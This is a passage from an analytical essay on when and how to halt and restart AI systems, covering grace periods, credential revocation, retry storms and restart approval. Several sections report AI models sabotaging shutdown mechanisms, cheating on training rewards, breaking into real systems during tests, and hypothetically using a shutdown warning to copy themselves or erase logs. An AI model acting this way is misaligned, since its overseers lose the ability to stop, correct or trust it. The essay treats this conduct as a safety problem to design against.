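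The reply is that an operator seldom knows at the start whether the harm is fast or slow. Because halting too slowly does much more harm than halting too quickly, the faster halt is the better guess when the speed is unknown. A few steps of warning also help most when the halt that follows is quick. This reply seems strong for agents that can act on the outside world. It is weaker for a chat service, where the operator can usually judge the speed from the complaint.

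As for diagnosis, a short check may save thousands of customers from an unnecessary halt. The model can be extended to cover this. Let C be the cost of an immediate halt, and suppose a check lasting D seconds would settle whether the alarm is real. Halting now costs C. Checking first costs p·(h·D + C), because the operator pays for the delay and the halt only if the alarm is real. Checking is therefore better if:

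**D < (1 − p)·C / (p·h)**

If there is an even chance that the alarm is real, with $10 of harm a second and $500 of work at stake, a check of up to 50 seconds is worthwhile. At $1,000 of harm a second, the limit is half a second. A 30-minute investigation at $10 a second is worthwhile only if the halt would cost more than $18,000.

So the premise allows checking only within a time limit. The staff who received the alert of June 27, 2026, about OpenAI's agents decided to let the test continue. People who have spent half an hour on a problem may feel they are about to solve it, and a rule that stops the system when time runs out keeps them from extending the check for that reason. Where the software allows it, the operator can also pause the system during the check, which is less disruptive than ending it.

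The third premise is the weakest. It holds for a chat reply and for most of a training job, but a half-finished payment or database migration can take days to sort out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents revocable legal authority, acknowledges that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting can cause significant economic loss. Shutting down the software that controls an insulin pump or a moving car could kill someone.

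Builders can make the premise true for much ordinary software, though. An agent with a journal, idempotency keys and a defined safe state for each action loses little when someone kills it. An immediate halt is then a reasonable default, and operators will be more willing to use it. Where an immediate halt can hurt someone, record-keeping doesn't remove the danger, and the default has to be a controlled stop. The argument therefore supports immediate halts for software built to handle them, but not as a general rule for systems that include AI.

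The FIA recommends the kill switch in trading as a last resort, for when other measures have failed or aren't feasible, and suggests that it might become redundant if everyone else's controls were good enough. But traders, brokers and exchanges each check an order's size and price before it reaches the market. An agent that can run any command has no comparable checks, so its operator will need the switch sooner.

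### A system that may be acting against its operators

In the model, the order to stop does not affect the harm. That assumption fails if the system may be working against its operators, because a grace period gives it advance warning. In 30 seconds, an agent could copy its files elsewhere, create an account for later use, schedule a new process or erase its logs.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an agent would use the warning this way, a 10 percent chance that an attempt would succeed, and $10 million of damage if it did. The warning alone then has an expected cost of $10,000, compared with $500 of work in progress. Shortening the grace period to five seconds may not reduce that cost by much, since software can do a great deal in five seconds.

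Experiments suggest that it is worth planning for models that resist shutdown. Perez describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues that tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97 percent of runs, even when their instructions explicitly told them to allow shutdown. Moving that instruction to the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over a user's message, made most models more likely to resist. In another benchmark, built from realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate for resisting shutdown was about 16 percent, among the lowest for any motive tested. Perez cautions that the high-pressure tests are stylized, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common the behavior is in real use.

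In the shutdown study, the models interfered with shutdown because they had unfinished work. A graceful halt might avoid this conflict by letting the system finish. That would be fine if the task were harmless, but an operator who suspects the system can't assume it is. The operator would also be relying on the system's own report of what work remained.

For such a system, the grace period should be zero, and the halt should come from outside without any message to the agent. Freezing the agent's virtual machine, as described earlier, meets these conditions. The operator also needs to stop the agent's other copies and sub-agents at the same moment, or the first one to disappear will warn the rest. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, deleting an agent's sandbox in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, cuts off its supervisor so that a frozen agent can't resume. NVIDIA also has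 a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the machine they run on. NVIDIA says this design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

The only good reason to delay a shutdown is that someone's safety depends on what the system controls. Even then, the operator should hand control to a separate fallback and cut the AI off, without giving the AI time to manage the handover.

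### Take away the power to act, then wind down

Many systems don't need a single grace period for everything. The operator can remove the power to act at once and give the rest of the program time to finish, as the earlier sections suggested for isolation and partial draining. A combined halt for an agent might go like this:

1. A control outside the agent program refuses every new tool call that could change anything, and revokes the agent's credentials and those of its sub-agents.
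2. The agent program withdraws any requests for approval that are still waiting for a person.
3. It collects the results of actions it has already sent, completes its journal and tells users what has stopped.
4. The operating system kills whatever remains at a fixed deadline.

The second step, withdrawing old approval requests, is easy to forget. If a request stays on someone's screen, that person may click "yes" five minutes after the halt and let the action run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of agent programs, includes this step in its rules for a stop. It also describes two options for when the program checks for a stop order. Checking once per step takes little computation, but a tool call can still start between the stop order and the next check. Checking before every tool call and every request to the model prevents this.

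In the model, the combined halt reduces h during the grace period. Suppose the system that does $1,000 of harm a second, for which an immediate halt was best and cost $500, does only $1 of harm a second once its actions are blocked. Blocking also ruins the half of the work that requires actions, so the operator loses $250 at once. For the other half, the best wait is about 64 seconds, with an expected loss of $42. The total expected loss is $292, compared with $500 for an immediate halt and $15,112 for an ordinary 30-second drain.

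The trade-off nearly disappears when all the harm comes from outside actions, the operator can block those actions at once, and the remaining work is internal. An agent that writes wrong addresses in a customer database and keeps a local journal meets all three. Blocking some actions while the agent keeps working takes finer controls than an off switch. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* argues that control systems need more options than allowing or denying each action. It describes six kinds of interruption and seven points in an agent's working loop where the control system must be able to step in.

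Blocking actions doesn't help when the output itself is harmful, as with the reply about making a poison. It can also be the wrong first step when people's safety depends on the system's actions, as with a car in traffic or a pump that delivers medicine. In those cases, something else has to take over before the AI's actions are blocked.

Actions already under way may also continue after an operator blocks new ones. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults among groups of agents, compares the stop controls in several agent frameworks and finds that stopping work in progress mostly depends on the running task responding to a stop request. A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel each one, and a cancellation may fail. AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft, can kill the processes that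 run an agent's code, but some other tools run until they finish, and the agent finishes handling its current message. After blocking new actions, an operator therefore still has to check with outside services to find out what the last few actions did.

The combined halt also fails against a system with credentials its operator doesn't know about. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that revoking an agent's authority should automatically invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Neither this nor expiring credentials can disable a key the agent stole or an account it opened elsewhere. If the operator suspects either, the wind-down in step 3 is too risky, and the operator should halt the agent immediately.

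### Defaults by type of system

These defaults are meant for an operator who knows little except that an alarm has gone off. Builders should replace the times with their own measurements.

| System | Do at once | Then allow | Choose differently if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Refuse new messages | About 30 seconds for replies in progress | The replies themselves are dangerous: cut them off |
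| Agent that edits company records | Block all changes | Up to a minute to complete the journal | It is halfway through a switch that its builders have marked as unsafe to leave: let separate software finish or reverse it |
| Agent that sends payments or messages | Block new ones and revoke its credentials | Long enough to learn the result of the last one, with a deadline | The company it deals with can answer later: end the agent now and look up the result |
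| Training job | Stop starting new steps | One complete save, kept apart from older checkpoints | The chips or the building are in danger, or the model is acting outside the job: halt immediately |
| Trading algorithm | Block new orders and cancel unfilled ones, except those that protect existing positions | No further time for the algorithm; a human trader takes over the positions | The positions are becoming more dangerous: allow only orders that reduce risk |
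| Vehicle or mobile robot | Hand control to a separate safety controller | As long as a controlled stop takes | It may have hit someone: stay still |
| Industrial plant or medical device | Switch from the AI to a preset fallback | The full shutdown sequence, if the equipment has to stop at all | The fault is in the equipment: follow its own emergency procedure |
| Model that critical services rely on | Switch those services to their fallbacks and block the harmful use | A few minutes for the services to confirm the switch | Every use of the model is dangerous: cut it off and phone them |
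| Any system suspected of acting against its operators | Freeze every known copy from outside, without warning, and cut network access and credentials | Nothing | Someone's safety depends on what it controls: start a separate fallback first |

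## Restarting after a halt

A halt disrupts users until the system works again, so an operator who counts only the work it interrupts will badly underestimate the harm. The restart can take longer than the problem that caused the halt. On October 20, 2026, a Google data center in Britain lost power at 7 a.m. Power returned to the server halls at 8:20, but the recovery of nearly all virtual machines took until 1:08 p.m., according to Google's incident report (2026). The restart took up almost four-fifths of the outage, which lasted just over six hours.

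### Accidents during start-up

A restart can also cause new accidents, and the best evidence comes from chemical plants. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports that safety incidents occur five times as often during start-up as during normal operation. This figure comes from a 1995 industry guidebook, which cites a 1992 survey of large property losses, so it probably reflects expensive accidents better than small ones.

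*Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article by two ExxonMobil engineers, gives a more widely quoted figure. A typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10 percent of its time in start-ups, shutdowns and other unusual conditions, but at least half of its incidents happen then. Incidents are therefore at least nine times as frequent per hour in these conditions as in normal operation. The article cites a 1998 analysis, which covered 500 incidents collected in 1996, according to LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*.

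The engineers' list of unusual conditions includes emergencies and leaks. If the 1998 analysis used the same criteria, some accidents are in the category only because they were accidents, so nine is too high. CSB (2005) found a much lower share. Three of the 38 major incidents it had investigated since 1998 happened during the start-up of continuous processes, although those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. The count leaves out start-ups of batch processes.

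None of these figures applies to software, which companies restart all the time, but some of the reasons behind them do. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists vague instructions, little practice, equipment in an unusual condition, pressure to resume and tired staff. AIChE's *Process Upsets Require Focus* (2024) adds that pressure to resume can cut short the search for the cause, so people repeat whatever worked last time.

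Repairs made during a halt can be dangerous too. In 2008, a Bayer plant in West Virginia restarted a pesticide unit after replacing its control system and a vessel. A runaway reaction blew up the new vessel and killed two people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company had skipped the standard review before start-up, hadn't tested and calibrated the equipment, and hadn't trained the operators well enough on the new controls. An AI system patched during a halt is also a new version, and its old safety record may no longer apply.

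### Google Cloud's red button

On June 12, 2025, much of Google Cloud began rejecting customers' requests. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on the status page of Google Cloud customer Ventrata, reprints Google's full report on the outage.

The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. On May 29, Google had added a quota check that couldn't handle blank fields, but nothing triggered the flaw during the rollout, so nobody noticed it. On June 12, a policy update with blank fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region and kept crashing each time it restarted.

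The new check came with a "red button", a kill switch for that check alone.

| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are working on the problem |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause |
| 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout is complete, and regions begin to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice, late because the outage also took down its status page |
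| About 2 hours | Every region except Iowa has recovered |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control has recovered in Iowa too |

The two-hour figure comes from a shorter report that Google (2025) published the next day, which puts the whole outage at three hours. Some products took up to an hour longer to clear their backlogs.

The button stopped the crashes, but so many copies of Service Control restarted at once in Iowa that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Engineers slowed the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases. Once everything was running, Google froze changes to Service Control until it could repair the software properly.

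### Why restarts cause surges

Suppose 6,000 programs restart at the same moment, and each has to read a table that can serve 200 requests a second. A program that gets no answer within five seconds abandons its request and sends a new one. The table serves 1,000 programs in time. The other 5,000 send new requests while the table is still working through the abandoned ones. If the programs had started evenly over a minute, the table would have received 100 requests a second and served them all.

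An overload like this can continue after its cause has gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30, with clients retrying every four steps. The server recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one it stayed overloaded even when new requests had fallen back to 30 per step, because it was busy answering retries of requests it had already served. In a simulation from *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), a server's queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load returned to normal.

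The usual remedy is randomized exponential back-off, which Service Control lacked. A client waits a random time of up to, say, one second before its first retry, and the limit doubles with each further retry. The randomness spreads out the retries, and the longer waits give the server time to catch up. In the retry storm that Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied, exponential back-off eliminated the failure. They prefer that the server answer original requests before retries, because that avoids the extra waiting.

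Back-off is less useful in a long outage. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, points out that when a million customers each visit a website about once a day, making each of them wait postpones the visits without reducing their number. Client software can still cap its retries, and AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a default quota that stops them when too many have failed. The operator also needs to admit traffic gradually, letting in only as much as the recovering system can handle and raising the limit in steps.

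AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a much slower recovery. Engineers repaired the original fault, in a database service, at 2:25 a.m. on October 20, 2025. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers then had to renew a lease, a temporary claim, on each of them. It had so many servers to cover that leases expired before it could finish, which added work to its queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines to clear their queues, and the system had restored the leases by 5:28. A backlog of network updates lasted until 10:36. Engineers began relaxing the limits at 11:23, and new virtual servers could start normally again at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the repair.

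An AI service has another reason to admit traffic slowly. Restarted chips have lost their conversation caches, and the server can handle fewer users than before the halt while it rebuilds those caches.

### A safe order

An operator could restart the agent that corrects customer records like this:

1. Keep the stop latched until a named person resets it, as with a machine's emergency stop. The latch also has to block automatic restarts and scheduled jobs, and survive a reboot.
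2. Find the cause. If nobody can, restart without the part that did the harm.
3. Reconcile in-flight work. Compare the agent's journal with the records of the database and any outside companies, and settle every action whose result is unknown.
4. Choose a checkpoint from before the fault began, which may be long before the alarm.
5. Restore credentials narrowly. The agent gets new ones that let it read records and propose corrections, and a person makes the changes.
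6. Start the monitors and safety filters, and then admit a small share of the traffic, such as 1 percent.
7. Watch the results, and widen the share in steps. Decide beforehand what would trigger another halt.

AWS followed the first two steps after its outage by disabling the faulty automation worldwide and planning to fix it before turning it back on. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and its agents were back on the internet the next day.

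The fourth step works only together with the second. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training, and went back three days to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared. It also changed the training tasks. Without that change, the model might well have learned the same tricks again.

The sixth step requires the filters to be working before customers use the system. Google reports that in February 2026 a faulty setting disrupted the safety filter for its Gemini models, and customers got errors for nearly two hours. The errors were inconvenient, but unfiltered answers could have been worse.

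How long the operator should watch depends on how rare the fault is. By the same rule of thumb as for testing a kill switch, the operator has to watch about 3,000 requests to be 95 percent sure of seeing a fault that affects one in 1,000. On a service that receives 100 requests a second, this takes 50 minutes with 1 percent of the traffic and 5 minutes with 10 percent. A fault that affects one request in a million would take about 35 days to find at 1 percent, so for rare faults it is better to replay the requests that caused the harm in a closed test environment. An overload may not show up at 1 percent at all, which is a good reason to increase the traffic in several steps.

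### What the kind of halt changes

AIChE notes that valves may be in different positions after an emergency shutdown than after a normal one, so a plant may need two restart procedures. Software may also need two, because an immediate halt can leave it in a different state than a graceful one.

| | After a graceful halt | After an immediate halt |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Usually ready to use | May need repair before anyone connects |
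| In-flight work | The journal should list what is unfinished | The last actions may have no recorded result |
| Newest checkpoint | Complete, but a faulty system may have written it | Possibly incomplete, so an older one may be needed |
| Clients | Some have already moved elsewhere | Many are retrying |

The British data center is an example of the right-hand column. Many of its storage devices had shut down uncleanly, and responders held back services that could have made the damage worse. They began readmitting traffic at 11:45 a.m., almost three and a half hours after the power returned.

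Three months earlier, a cooling failure had heated a data hall in the Netherlands to 44°C. Some machines overheated and shut down, and engineers then turned off the others they could reach to protect hardware and customers' data (Google, 2026). They later brought the equipment back in a controlled sequence. One storage service returned within three hours of the cooling being restored, but another service took five and a half hours, and engineers had to wait for a technician to reach the site. A deliberate shutdown therefore doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. The two sites ran different equipment, so we can't tell from them which kind of halt is generally faster to recover from.

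### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes two interruptions involving reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for good results. Engineers call a task and its scoring system an environment.

The first interruption came in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt its checks. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some let the model earn rewards by cheating. The company flagged over 10 percent of the environments, for problems that ranged from rewarding cheating to being broken.

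The second followed the discovery that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests.

| What Anthropic stopped | For how long | Conditions for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to production environments | About a month | Flagged environments had to be fixed, and every fixed one certified again |
| Its own hacking tests of unreleased models | "Briefly" | A monitor that blocks escape attempts in real time, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
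| Outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models | Not stated, but over by August 31 | Partners follow rules such as no internet access by default and continuous monitoring |
| Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | A similar monitor; some environments still await manual review or a better monitor |

Anthropic resumed most of this model testing before it had finished investigating. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026), an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models, was still only planned.

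The company had evidence that flawed training environments contributed to the break-ins, but not proof that they caused them. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

Partly resuming seems defensible, because better isolation can work regardless of why the models misbehaved, and some of the riskiest environments stayed off. Human review is the weak point, since Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about environments as false alarms. The reliability of a condition like "fixed and certified" therefore depends on the reviewers who apply it.

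### Who should decide

Suppose a halted AI service earns its operator $200,000 an hour, and a ten-hour check would show whether the fault is gone. Waiting would cost the company $2 million in earnings. There is a 5 percent chance that the fault remains and would do $100 million of damage, a fifth of which the company would have to pay. Restarting without the check has an expected cost of $5 million, but the company bears only $1 million of it. The company saves money by restarting at once, although other people would be better off if it waited.

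For an ordinary outage that mostly hurts the company and its customers, the engineers on duty can decide whether to restart. When the fault could harm outsiders, the decision should go to someone whose pay and targets don't depend on the service's revenue. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommends involving higher management when workers can't verify that equipment is safe to open, but senior managers also face pressure over revenue. Written conditions for restarting help more if the company sets them before the pressure to restart begins. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in spring 2026, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work.

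If a system was halted after deaths or a loss of control, someone outside the company should have to approve the restart. The US government ordered the halt of Fable 5 and later approved its restart. Few AI laws provide for stopping a running system, so a company can't count on the law to settle who may restart one.

An outside reviewer may instead keep the system off for too long, because people will blame the reviewer for an accident after a restart but probably not for another week without a service that hospitals use. In the example, if customers lost $4 million during the ten-hour check, waiting would cost $6 million in total and restarting at once would be the better choice. The reviewer should therefore have to give an answer with reasons by a deadline, and should be able to approve a partial restart, such as a chat service without tools. If the deadline passes without an answer, the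 system should stay off and a second reviewer should decide.
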